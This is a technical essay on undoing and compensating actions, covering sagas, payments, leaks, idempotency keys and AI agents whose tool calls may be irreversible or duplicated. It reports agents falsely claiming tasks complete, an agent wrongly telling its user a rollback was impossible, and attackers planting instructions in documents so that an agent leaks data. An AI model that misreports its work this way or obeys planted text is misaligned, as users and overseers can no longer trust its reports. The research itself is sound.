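Under Gray's rule, a real action must wait until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only records the intended action in its log. If the transaction commits, the system carries out the waiting actions. Each action has its own number so that the system can discard duplicates after a crash. A cash machine that follows this rule does not dispense cash until the bank has committed the withdrawal.

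The rule protects against a transaction that aborts, but not against one that commits a wrong decision. A program that has chosen the wrong customer will commit the payment and then pay that customer. The rule also fails when a program needs the result of a real action before it can continue. For example, if an agent emails a hotel to ask whether it accepts dogs, the agent can't delay the email until the trip is booked, because the answer determines which hotel to book.

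In the 1981 paper, compensation was for smaller transactions that had already committed, such as an airline booking, and real actions could only be deferred. In a later interview, *A Conversation with Jim Gray* in Dr. Dobb's, Gray said that real actions need compensations too. He gave three more examples of them: firing a missile, drilling a hole in metal and handing somebody a dollar bill. To get the dollar back, he would have to ask for it, which he called "really another action". Lindsay makes the same point about the missile, whose compensation might be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

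### What a compensation leaves behind

These two positions are compatible. Gray's paper is about whether the earlier state can return, while Lindsay's example shows only that the program has something sensible to do next. That is almost always true, since the program can at least apologise. If an apology always counted as compensation, every action could be compensated, and the term would not help anyone decide what a program should be allowed to do. It is more useful to ask what is still wrong after the best available response.

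| Action | Best available response | What is still wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a wrong price on a page that nobody has opened | put the old price back | nothing | restoration |
| Book a hotel room by mistake | cancel it for a fee of 30 dollars | the fee | compensation with a remainder |
| Drill a hole in the wrong part of a steel plate | use another plate | the cost of the plate and some lost time | compensation with a remainder |
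| Drill a hole in an ancient bronze mask | repair the mask | the original is damaged | no compensation |
| Fire a missile at the wrong target | correct the stock record and apologise | deaths and destruction | no compensation |

Compensation works best when a substitute is as good as the original. Money is the clearest case, because any 80 dollars will replace any other 80 dollars. A factory can also replace a steel plate that has a hole in it, but a museum can't replace an ancient mask with the same physical damage, and nothing will replace the only copy of a photograph.

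Somebody also has to decide how large a remainder is acceptable. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if a known further action, with a known maximum cost, leads to a state that the responsible person accepts. An action that can be cancelled for a 30-dollar fee meets this test, but one that takes a lawsuit of unknown length to undo does not.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies a looser test to the actions of agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task. It calls an action compensable if a further action can make the situation acceptable under the new instructions, and irreversible if no such action exists or taking it would be impractical. It lists a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi, by contrast, put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even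 if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards.

### Why some actions cannot be reversed

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: somebody must have recorded that state in full, the actor must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An action is irreversible if it fails any of these conditions, and it can become irreversible over time, since an action that meets all three today may not meet them next week.

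Some actions cannot be reversed because they destroy information about the earlier state. A program that adds one to a count of bookings can reverse the step by subtracting one, without a record of the original count. But if it sets a price to 300 dollars, it needs a record of the old price, which could have been 280 or 310. Mathematically, an operation has an inverse only if different starting states always lead to different results. Deleting a file is the extreme case, because the result is the same whatever the file contained.

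Overwriting data destroys the old value unless a log has stored it and the log survives. Gray compared a lost log to the trail of crumbs that a bird ate in "Hansel and Gretel". He also observed that accountants had avoided the problem for centuries by leaving old entries unchanged and correcting mistakes with new ones. Early computer systems worked similarly, reading an old tape and writing a new one, but most disk-based systems write over the old data because that is faster.

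*Parallax* (2026) describes a safety system for agents that copies a file, setting or database record before an agent overwrites or deletes it. The paper claims that no action within the system's "domain of control" is then truly irreversible. This is reasonable for lost information if the copy is complete and the agent can't delete it too. But the claim is limited to what the system controls, and the paper excludes emails, published messages and requests to other companies' services.

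An action can become irreversible just because time passes. Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel for three nights at 120 dollars a night. Cancelling is free until 18:00 on Tuesday and costs 120 dollars after that. If the guest does not arrive, the hotel charges the full 360 dollars.

| When somebody notices the mistake | Cost of reversing the booking |
|---|---|
| Tuesday at noon | nothing |
| Wednesday at noon | 120 dollars |
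| After the arrival date | 360 dollars, with nothing left to cancel |

The agent's action is the same in all three cases, so a label such as "compensable" is incomplete without a date. Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for the period in which an undo works. Restoring from a backup also works only for a certain period.

Waiting can also be irreversible, so a rule that delays every risky action will prevent some permanent mistakes and cause others. For example, if an agent waits for somebody's approval before submitting a visa application and the deadline passes, no later action can submit it on time.

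### Payments

A payment is hard to reverse mainly because somebody else ends up with the money. The difficulty depends on how far the payment has been processed and on the payment system's rules. Suppose the travel site charges a customer's card 800 dollars.

| Stage | What has happened | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | the customer's bank has set the money aside | the site cancels the authorisation (a *void*), or it expires | the customer can't use the money for a few days |
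| Capture | the site has asked for the money | a void may still be possible before the banks process the request | the same short delay |
| Settlement | the site has received the money | the site sends a refund | fees, and a wait of several days |
| Dispute | the customer has complained to the bank | the bank takes the money back from the site (a *chargeback*) | a fee for the site, and possibly an argument over who is right |

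A void is close to aborting a transaction, because the site withdraws its request before any money has moved. A refund is a compensation, because it is a new payment in the opposite direction. The site may not recover the fee it paid to process the original charge, and the customer can lose money even if the site returns every dollar. For example, a customer whose card account is in euros pays 720 euros for an $800 charge when a dollar costs 0.90 euros. If a dollar is worth 0.88 euros on the day of the refund, the customer gets back 704 euros.

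A chargeback is less dependable. The customer has to request it before a deadline, for a reason the card network accepts, and the site can contest it with evidence, such as a record that the customer used the ticket. The program that made the charge can't start a chargeback, so a programmer should not count it as the compensation for a step in a saga.

Some bank transfers have no equivalent of a chargeback. In Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks, a payment is final once the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank. The sender can ask for the money back, but the system does not take it from the recipient.

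Banks have good reason to want transfers to be final, because the receiving bank can then safely let its customer spend the money. If a later failure could reverse a transfer, the bank might already have paid the money out to somebody else. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually final too, and the sender often doesn't know whom to ask for the money back.

Zhai and colleagues give a settled payment as an example of an irreversible action, as does *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications. A payment is harder for the payer to reverse than for the recipient. If the travel site's agent charges a customer twice, the site has the extra 800 dollars and can return it. If the agent transfers 800 dollars to the wrong hotel, only the hotel can return it, which an honest hotel will probably do but a fraudster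 won't.

A tool that collects money is usually easier to compensate for than one that pays it out. A refund is a standard compensation, but it is also a payment out, so an agent that refunds the wrong customer may not be able to correct the mistake.

### Messages and leaks

If a sender deletes a message from a server, its readers still know what it said. Whether a correction helps depends on how the message does harm. Suppose the travel site's agent emails a customer that a rental car will be ready at 08:00, but the office opens at 09:00. The email does no harm until the customer acts on it, so a correction that arrives the evening before the pickup will prevent the problem. Similarly, Yang and colleagues describe a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification.

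If an agent attaches another customer's passport to an email, the harm begins when somebody opens the attachment, and a second email can't reverse it. Even a request to delete the file may draw attention to it.

Zhai and colleagues are therefore right about some emails, and Waghmare and Sufi about others. A single tool sends both kinds, and nobody can tell which kind a message will be before the agent has written it. The severe class is therefore the safer default for a tool that can send any text to anyone, but it seems too strict for one that can only send customers their own pick-up times in a fixed format. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme never moves a disclosure into a milder class, so it cannot make this exception.

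When stored data leaks, some of the secrets in it matter only because they give access to something else, while others do harm simply by being known.

| What leaked | What the owner can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A password | replace it, so that the old one opens nothing | anything an intruder did before the change |
| A card number | ask the bank for a new card | payments made before the bank blocked the old one |
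| A home address | move house, at great cost | the old address may still help somebody find the person |
| A medical record | ask recipients to delete it, and seek damages | people know the diagnosis |

Replacing a leaked password takes minutes, but it does not reverse anything an intruder has already done with it. If a password leaked at 09:00 and staff replaced it at 11:00, they still need to examine two hours of activity. They should replace the password before reviewing that activity, because the amount they have to check grows until they do.

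No compensating transaction can make a disclosed medical record private again. A court may award the patient money, which lawyers would call compensation, but this doesn't undo the disclosure. The harm depends partly on how many people read the record. If a hospital sends it to the wrong doctor, who is bound by confidentiality and deletes it, the remaining harm may be slight. If the hospital publishes the same record on the web, it can't find out who has a copy.

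An agent can also leak data without using a tool that sends messages. When it fetches a web page, it sends the page's address to the site's operator, who can read any data the agent has put in that address, such as a customer's name and diagnosis. An attacker can try to cause this by planting instructions in a document the agent will read. Waghmare and Sufi's software guards against this by tracking the session. Once an agent has read any data, the software moves every call that could carry data outside into the most severe class, unless the destination is on an approved list.

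### Making actions easier to undo

Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has acted, a better model or plan can't make the action easier to reverse. The difficulty depends on the tools, and a developer can reduce it by adding a way to cancel, making actions reversible by default, or delaying the irreversible part. Many everyday programs already do some of this.

With *soft deletion*, a program marks a record as deleted and hides it instead of erasing it. If the deletion was a mistake, the program restores the record by removing the mark. After a set period, perhaps 30 days, it erases the record permanently.

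Soft deletion complicates the rest of the program. Every search has to leave out the hidden records, and if a programmer forgets this, customers will see bookings they have deleted. A customer who closes an account and later opens another with the same email address may get an error, because the hidden account still uses that address. The site also has to permanently delete some records promptly. In the European Union, for instance, people can often require a company to erase their personal data. Soft deletion also doesn't protect records from an agent that has permission to delete them permanently.

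The "undo send" button in an email program appears to call a message back, but it works by delay:

1. The user presses "send", and the program reports that it has sent the message.
2. The program actually keeps the message in a queue. Gmail lets users choose a wait of up to 30 seconds.
3. If the user presses "undo" in that time, the program takes the message out of the queue.
4. Otherwise it sends the message, and the button disappears.

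An email program with an undo option waits for a fixed time before it sends a message. If the user undoes the send during that time, no recipient ever sees the message, so the undo is a true restoration. Gray's rule about real actions works in the same way, except that the wait lasts until a commit instead of for a fixed time.

The right delay before sending an email depends on how soon somebody is likely to notice a mistake. Thirty seconds can be enough for a person who spots a wrong name right after pressing "send", but it is little use for an agent that nobody is watching. Suppose an agent sends 500 emails a day, five of which contain mistakes. Staff check the queue once an hour and catch four out of five mistakes among the emails they see. If every email waits for an hour, the staff stop four faulty emails a day, and the other 496 arrive an hour late. With a delay of only 30 seconds,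 the staff will see about four emails a day in the queue and will almost never catch a mistake.

Delaying a newsletter by an hour does no harm, but delaying a gate-change notice that long could make a customer miss the change, so a program can set the delay for each type of message. Deletions are rarely urgent, so the program can delay them much longer, as Railway now does for 48 hours.

If the agent drafts an email and leaves it for a person to send, its own action is as easy to reverse as editing a file, with no time limit. Sending the email is no easier to reverse, but the decision to send it now belongs to a person, who may read the draft carefully or may send 50 drafts without reading them.

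Other designs limit what an outsider receives. An agent can send a link to a document instead of a copy, so that the owner can disable the link later. Disabling it is a complete remedy if nobody has opened the link, and the access log will usually show whether anyone has. A password that expires after an hour limits the harm from a leak, even an unnoticed one. For a booking, a seat hold serves much the same purpose as a draft.

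When a tool has no milder form, software can at least tell users what it can't undo. Before a rollback, Yang and colleagues' system shows the user which steps it would restore and flags those it can't compensate for automatically. It also locks the irreversible items on the screen and attaches an explanation. The user can then see which steps need follow-up by hand, such as telephoning a customer.

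### Sorting tools into classes

Software can treat reversible and irreversible tools differently only after someone has classified them. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, R0 to R4, and have applied them to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They wrote the registry of ratings with help from AI and describe the ratings as drafts. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them.

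| Class | Meaning | Tools in the registry | Ratings in the review that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | the call changes nothing outside the program | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | the actor can put back a recorded state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | a known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | 18 | 5 of 16 |
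| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | the call discloses something, destroys it without a copy, or has another lasting consequence | 115 | 30 of 34 |

About 21% of the 536 tools are in the most severe class. Most of the tools only look things up, and among the 203 that change something, the share is 57%. Only 31 of those 203 are restorable, which suggests that few tools that act on the world have actions that can be undone exactly.

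The scheme is deliberately cautious and bases a tool's basic class on the worst thing the tool can do, although rules can assign a milder class to particular requests. A tool that can run any database command may therefore be in a severe class even if an agent uses it mainly to read data. The software usually treats tools it does not recognise as irreversible.

The review agreed with the registry on 75 of the 148 ratings. It gave 67 tools a more severe class and six a milder one. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might observe an action, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for a possible failure. The restorable class had the lowest agreement, with only one of its 31 ratings confirmed. A restorable action has to meet all three conditions, so a reviewer who doubts any of them will choose another class.

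Agreement on only half the ratings may understate the registry's reliability, because the sample included every restorable and compensable tool but only about a tenth of those with no effect, which are much easier to judge. If agreement within each class were the same across the whole registry, about 74% of the ratings would match. By the same method, about 31% of the tools would be in the most severe class instead of 21%. Both estimates are rough, because they assume that a few dozen tools from each class represent the rest.

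The review is also weak evidence about which ratings are correct. Sufi is an author of the scheme and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved in batches ratings that an AI had proposed. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong because it did not account for a setting that lets a tool write to a file. Waghmare and Sufi say that this was not an independent check. The review mostly shows that one person and an AI can read the same definitions and choose classes that differ from the registry's, even with time to think about each tool.

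MCP's own labels are a poor substitute for the registry's classes. A tool's developer can mark it as read-only, destructive, or open to outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 of them. Their conversion never produces the class "compensable", and it would count a tool that makes refundable hotel bookings as irreversible simply because the tool contacts another company.

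### How often agents take irreversible actions

The number of irreversible tools does not show how often agents use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build agents on the company's models. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so on that point its definition is closer to Waghmare and Sufi's than to Zhai and colleagues'.

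The share of tools is about 27 times the share of actions, but the two figures don't conflict. Suppose an agent has five tools, and only the one that sends email is irreversible. If the agent reads 60 files, runs 39 searches and edits, and sends one email, then 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 1% of its actions are.

Zhai and colleagues overlook this difference. They define a task's *reversibility ratio*, ρ, as the share of its available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. They conclude that an agent that takes *n* actions should expect at least (1 − ρ)*n* of them to be hard or impossible to reverse. If four of the five tools in the example are harmless, ρ is 0.8 and the formula predicts at least 20 such actions out of 100, but the agent takes only one. The formula holds only if an agent uses its risky tools at least as often, on average, as the others.

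Anthropic's sample also tends to lower the figure for irreversible actions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and coding agents make many small edits that are easy to reverse. Because the researchers sampled calls rather than tasks, an agent that edits a file 200 times counts for far more than one that makes a single payment.

The figure is also uncertain because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Claude could see the text around each call but not the customer's wider system, so it might have labelled an email as irreversible when the customer's software was holding it for review, or a deletion as reversible when no backup existed. Some of the calls were probably tests with no real consequences. The 0.8% suggests that irreversible actions are a small minority, but it is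 not a precise rate.

Even when few actions are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-action tasks would include at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). The real proportion is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to occur together in the same tasks. An agent that answers customers' emails takes one in almost every task, while an agent that tidies code may never take any.

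The share may also be changing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,000 MCP tools and found that tools that directly change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of usage over 16 months. Most of them did work of moderate importance, such as editing files, and a program can reverse an edit if it has saved a copy. But Stein also found tools for financial transactions, which a program cannot reverse by restoring a saved copy.

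## Steps whose outcome is unknown: retries, duplicates and restored agents

Before a program can undo a step, it has to know whether the step took place. A saga compensates for the steps its log marks as complete, and an operator who restores a snapshot needs a list of what the program has already sent. If the reply to a request is lost, neither record shows whether that step took place. Engineers have known about this problem for decades but disagree about where to solve it. Some expect a careful program, or a good enough language model, to check what happened before acting again. Others reply that the program sometimes can't find out, so the receiving service has to prevent duplicates.

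### A payment request that times out

Suppose the travel site asks a payment company to charge a customer's card 800 dollars and receives no reply within 30 seconds. The program cannot determine whether the request never arrived, the company charged the card but its reply was lost, or the request is still in a queue and the company will charge the card in another minute.

| What really happened | The program sends the charge again | The program sends a refund | The program does nothing |
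|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | one charge, as intended | the company finds no charge to refund | the customer has a trip but has not paid |
| The company charged the card, but its reply got lost | the customer pays 1,600 dollars | the customer gets the money back, and the trip is unpaid | the customer has paid, but the site's records don't show it |
| The request is still in a queue | the customer pays 1,600 dollars once both requests arrive | the company finds nothing to refund, then charges the card | the customer pays later, and the site's records don't show it |

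No response is right in all three cases. A refund can also do harm when the request never arrived. For example, if the site refunds by bank transfer, it gives away 800 dollars it never received.

Doing nothing can cost the user money, even when it seems cautious. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on an apartment. The letting agency's agent then demands far too much personal data, and security software correctly halts the task. The user loses the deposit and receives an error message. An agent that stopped at every timeout would leave people in the same position.

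### Checking before trying again

The program could look up the charge before sending it again, but only if the payment company offers such a query and keeps its answers up to date.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well AI agents do this. Li built six simulated services, including billing and email, and made requests to them fail in various ways. Nine models were instructed to perform every action exactly once while carrying out tasks such as billing several customers. A ledger hidden from the agents recorded what really happened, so Li could count every duplicate, even one that an agent later refunded. The table shows how often eight of the models duplicated an action. Li left the ninth out of the combined results because it completed only part of the tests.

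| Fault | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted, but reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The service acted 90 seconds after the agent sent the request | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The strongest models nearly always checked after a timeout whether the service had acted, and this worked well if it already had. If the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, the agent sent the request again, and both copies took effect. When a request was delivered twice, the agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to check.

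Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always completes the task within ten minutes if its first request is lost, which means it must send the request again within that time. Now suppose the first request is delayed and arrives after 20 minutes. For the first ten minutes, every query gives the same answer as if the request had been lost, so the agent sends it again. The action then takes place twice, unless the service can recognise the repeat.

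If a service promised to act on every request within a fixed time, an agent could wait that long before checking the outcome, but few services publish such a limit. With the 90-second delay, waiting two minutes led to the right number of actions in 99% of Li's runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes.

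A query that misses delayed requests can be worse than no query. After faults in which the service did act, the strongest models duplicated 13% of the actions they could not look up, but 28% of those they could look up in an up-to-date list. When they had no query, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew what had happened, though a real operator might not.

Telling an agent that software will check on its behalf can cause a similar problem. When one strong model was told that Li's runtime would check before any repeat, the model asked the operator less often, and its rate of duplicates after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

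### Making repeats harmless

The payment company can make checking unnecessary by recognising repeated requests:

1. Before sending the charge, the program creates a unique key for it, such as "trip 512, payment 1", and writes the key to its log.
2. It sends the key with the request.
3. The company charges the card and stores the key with its reply.
4. If the program hears nothing, it sends the same request again with the same key.
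5. The company finds the key, leaves the card alone and returns the stored reply.

This works in all three cases in the payment example. If the first request is still in a queue, whichever copy arrives first takes effect and the company ignores the other. The program has to log the key before making the call, as *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* points out, because it will need the same key again after a crash.

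Li repeated some of the tests with services that accepted a key for every action. Across four models, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, and most of the remaining duplicates came from first requests sent without a key. Under the original rules, the services accepted a key for only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed one. With those services, an ordinary software library that automatically retried failed requests cut the share of runs with neither a duplicate nor a missing action from 72% to 50%, because it repeated actions before the model received any error.

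The company also has to store the key at the right moment. If its server makes the change and crashes before storing the key, a retry will repeat the change. If it stores the key first and crashes before making the change, the retry will receive a success message for something that never happened. In *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, Lee, Park and colleagues present RIFL, a system that avoids both errors. RIFL writes a *completion record* in the same step as the change, so a crash leaves either both or neither. In an example from RAMCloud, the storage system they tested it on, client 5's request 9 changes a value from 1 to 2. The server stores the 2 together with a record that the request succeeded. If the client repeats the request, the server finds the record and sends the result again. RIFL added less than 5% to the time each request took.

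A completion record also prevents a mistake that idempotence allows. Suppose a program sets a fare to 300 dollars and the reply gets lost. A member of staff then raises the fare to 340, and the program's retry puts it back to 300, erasing the staff member's change even though setting a fare is idempotent. *Paper review* (2016), a blog post about RIFL, puts this as "at least once + idempotence != exactly-once". With a completion record, the server would recognise the retry and leave the fare at 340.

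RIFL works because one system stores both the value and the record that the request was completed. A payment company can't write to a bank's ledger and its own database in one step, so it needs the bank to accept a key too. Keys may also expire. If the company deletes them after 24 hours and the program is down for a weekend, a retry on Monday could charge the card again.

If the outcome is still unknown, the site can reconcile its log with the payment company's records. Each morning it downloads the previous day's charges, matches them to its own entries by reference number and investigates the differences. It refunds duplicates and resends missing charges. The comparison also finds double deliveries, which cause no error, but the customer may notice one first.

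The site should not rely on the agent's own report for this, because Li's agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they caused a duplicate.

| Remedy | What the receiver has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Status query | let the program look up its requests, with current answers | misses requests still on their way |
| Waiting, then a query | act on every request within a published time | slow, and few services publish a limit |
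| Key | remember each key and ignore repeats | the sender must reuse the same key before it expires |
| Completion record | store the record and the change in one step | covers only data that the receiver itself stores |
| Reconciliation | supply a full list of its actions with the sender's references | finds mistakes only afterwards |

### Replaying a workflow from its log

A programmer can leave much of the logging to a *durable execution* system, which resumes a program after a crash:

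1. While the program runs, the system logs its requests and their results.
2. After a crash, the system starts the program again from the beginning.
3. When the program makes a request that already has a result in the log, the system supplies that result without making the request again.
4. When the log runs out, the program is back where it stopped, and it continues with real requests.

The program must make the same requests in the same order each time. If it chooses a hotel at random, for instance, the system has to log the random number and supply it again during the replay.

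Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues (2021) prove in *Durable Functions* that crashes don't visibly affect the internal state of a program running on Microsoft's system of that name. The system can't reliably tell a slow machine from a dead one, so two machines may run the same step at once. Each tries to save its new state and outgoing messages together. The storage accepts them only if the state the machine started from is still current, so once one machine has saved its work, the other's is rejected.

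The proof leaves out calls to outside services. A machine may charge a card before the storage rejects its work, and the machine whose work the storage accepts may charge the card too. Burckhardt and colleagues say that including such calls would require a different guarantee, because people outside the system can see the duplicates. *Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (2021) identifies the proof's assumption that a single store under the system's control holds all the state anyone can observe. Transactions in a single database depend on much the same condition.

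Beldi, a similar system described in *Fault-tolerant and Transactional Stateful Serverless Workflows (extended version)* (2020), guarantees that calls through its own interface take effect exactly once, but only that other calls happen at least once. Durable execution therefore reduces the number of steps that need an idempotency key, but a payment to an outside company still needs one.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that logs each call to an outside service before making it. If a crash leaves the result unclear, the runtime marks it as unknown and does not repeat the call. If the service supports receipts, the runtime can request one. Otherwise, the outcome stays unknown and the task can be flagged for attention.

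### When a restored agent words its request differently

A conventional program can find its old key in the log, but an AI agent may write each request afresh, including the reference number that the service uses as a key. If the agent is restored to a snapshot taken before a payment, it may therefore pay again under a new reference, and the bank treats this as another payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the settings meant to make a model repeatable do not guarantee identical text, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

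In a small test by Zheng and colleagues with simulated services, an agent repeated the action after all ten restores, while ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated tool calls or related faults in each. None guaranteed that a call would take effect only once. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how five frameworks stop and resume, describes this evidence as a proof of concept and a survey of issues. That seems fair, because the test used one model and always restored the agent to a point just before the action. It shows that the fault can occur but not how often. Zheng and colleagues also warn that somebody could exploit the fault deliberately.

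Agents that remember their first attempt do much better. In Li's tests with keys, agents repeated a delayed request 490 times. They reused the original key 432 times, causing no duplicates, and created a new key twice. In the other 56 cases, the first request had no key. The comparison suggests that the runtime should create the keys and store them where a restore can't erase them.

The runtime would still have to recognise when a new request has the same purpose as an old one. A second payment of 500 dollars to the same person could be a mistake or another instalment. ACRFence, a proposed system for making this decision, would keep a log, outside the agent, of every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the purpose was the same, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without repeating the action. If the purpose was different,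 it would block the call until the agent explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues have not evaluated a working version, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes.

### Choosing the next step from the evidence

An agent that faces an unknown outcome may be able to query, wait, retry, compensate or hand the task to a person. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, tested whether planning several steps ahead helps an agent choose among these options. Their software lists every situation that fits the evidence so far. It rejects any action, such as a retry that might duplicate a notification, if the action would break a rule in any of those situations, however unlikely. It counts a task as complete only if the goal is met in every situation on the list.

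The study compared five methods on 37 simulated cases. Stopping immediately completed two cases. The other four methods, which ranged from simple rules to a planner that looked up to six steps ahead, each completed 28. The planner incurred 188 units in simulated fees, compared with 192 for one set of simple rules, but took 9.5 seconds of total computing time, compared with 0.14 for the rules. Planning ahead therefore gained very little. In two further cases the goal was met but the result did not count, in one because the available evidence could not confirm it and in the other because the action took effect after its authorisation had expired.

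Zhu and colleagues then tested two small language models on 29 of the cases. Each model attempted every case twice, once with only the evidence and once with the evidence and the planner's recommended next step. The same safety check screened every action.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Actions the models proposed | 399 | 272 |
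| Proposals rejected as unsafe | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

Whenever a model completed a case with the evidence alone, it also completed that case with the recommendation. The improvement came from eight of the 19 task types, and the other eleven showed no overall difference. Zhu and colleagues did not test recommendations from the simple rules, which had matched the planner in the earlier comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that a clear recommendation helps a small model, but not that it has to come from a planner.

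The software also had far more information than a real agent would. It received a complete list of what each service might do, including how long each action might take and whether later attempts might fail. If a real service did something not on the list, the safety check could approve a harmful action. Zhu and colleagues also used all 19 types of task while developing the system, so the results may not carry over to new types.

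### How often outcomes are unknown in real use

None of these studies measures how often agents face an unknown outcome. Li caused the faults deliberately, Zhu and colleagues wrote their own cases, and Zheng and colleagues relied on problems that users and developers had reported. How much protection is worthwhile depends heavily on this frequency. Suppose a company's agents send a million requests a month that change something. If 0.1% get no clear answer and 5% of those are still on their way, 50 requests a month will be delayed. At the 56% rate in Li's tests, they would cause 28 duplicates. If only 0.01% get no clear answer and 1% of those are delayed, there would be about one duplicate every two months.

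To settle the question, researchers would need records from both the agent runtime and the receiving service. The runtime can count the requests that time out or return an unclear error, but only the receiving service's records would show which of them took effect, and when. Researchers could compare a random sample of agents' requests with the services' records a few days later. The sample should include requests that appeared to succeed, since a double delivery causes no error. It would also have to be large, because if 0.01% of requests had unknown outcomes, a million requests would contain only about 100 of them, and perhaps one delayed request.

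## Who should write and run an AI agent's undo

Even with a complete record of the steps taken, somebody has to supply the action that undoes each one. An ordinary saga has a fixed list of steps, so a programmer can write a compensation for each, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it works. Engineers have proposed that the language model plan the compensations, that the agent runtime work them out from its log, or that the people who build each tool supply its inverse beforehand.

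*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal for an agent runtime with undo. People would let a model act, inspect the results and roll back the ones they did not want, instead of checking its actions beforehand. The design combined undo with limits on how much damage an action could cause.

### The model plans the compensations

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, have a language model plan the undo together with the task. Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of 5,000 dollars:

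1. The model proposes several itineraries, and the user comments on them and picks one.
2. The system turns the chosen itinerary into a saga of five bookings: the flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. It pairs each booking with a cancellation.
3. Software outside the model records what a cancellation will need, such as booking numbers and deadlines. It also records which bookings depend on which others.
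4. If a booking fails, the system runs the cancellations, and the model replans only the affected part of the trip.

The best argument for this approach is that a model can take account of what each step was for. Suppose the Cologne hotel has no rooms. A fixed saga would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight. A model can keep all three if another hotel in Cologne has a room. It can also propose a compensation for a tool that has no predefined one, such as a booking service the agent has just discovered.

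The main objection is that a model can lose track of what has already happened. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, models had to plan car journeys before a wedding. At 1 p.m. they learned that an accident had tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport just after one, although the driver had already been there and collected two guests. An undo based on that version of events would miss completed steps. Replit's agent made a similar mistake when it wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible.

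SagaLLM reduces this risk by keeping the history outside the model and having separate agents check each plan. Chang and Geng gave each checking agent only a short text, because models overlook details more often in long ones. Their tests compared the plans that different models produced for four scheduling problems. But no agent had to cancel a booking, so the tests do not show how often a model's planned compensations work.

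### The runtime works from its log

Perera and colleagues would relieve the model of most of the work of recovery. Their runtime extension, Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), uses its log of the agent's tool calls to recover when one fails. On the trip with the flight, the hotel and the car, it would work as follows:

1. The agent books the flight and the hotel. RAC logs both calls as completed, with the booking numbers from the replies.
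2. The rental company refuses. RAC uses the error code, and a language model if necessary, to decide whether the problem is temporary. If the company's server were down, RAC would retry with a pause between attempts. "No cars left" is permanent, so it moves on.
3. RAC asks a language model for an alternative call, perhaps to another rental company. If that call succeeds, the trip continues.
4. If it fails too, RAC rebuilds the order of events from the log and reverses it, so that each step comes before the steps it depended on. The agent chose the hotel to suit the flight, so RAC cancels the hotel first.
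5. For each completed call, RAC finds the tool that compensates for it, fills in the booking number and makes the call.
6. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the cancellations to the text the model reads. The model can then tell the customer or start again.

The summary matters because later steps may depend on the outcome. Perera and colleagues describe a task in which one agent changes a flight and a hotel booking, and a second agent then charges a fee for the change. If the hotel refuses its change, RAC reverses the flight change and records this in the summary, so the second agent can tell that there is nothing to charge for.

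RAC has to pair each reversible tool with the tool that reverses it. The agent's developer can list the pairs, or a tool's developer can add a line to the tool's MCP description, such as one stating that `cancel_flight` compensates for `book_flight`. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to find the pair and work out which earlier result supplies the booking number. Putting the pair in the tool's description takes the least work, because the developer writes it once and every agent that uses the tool can use it.

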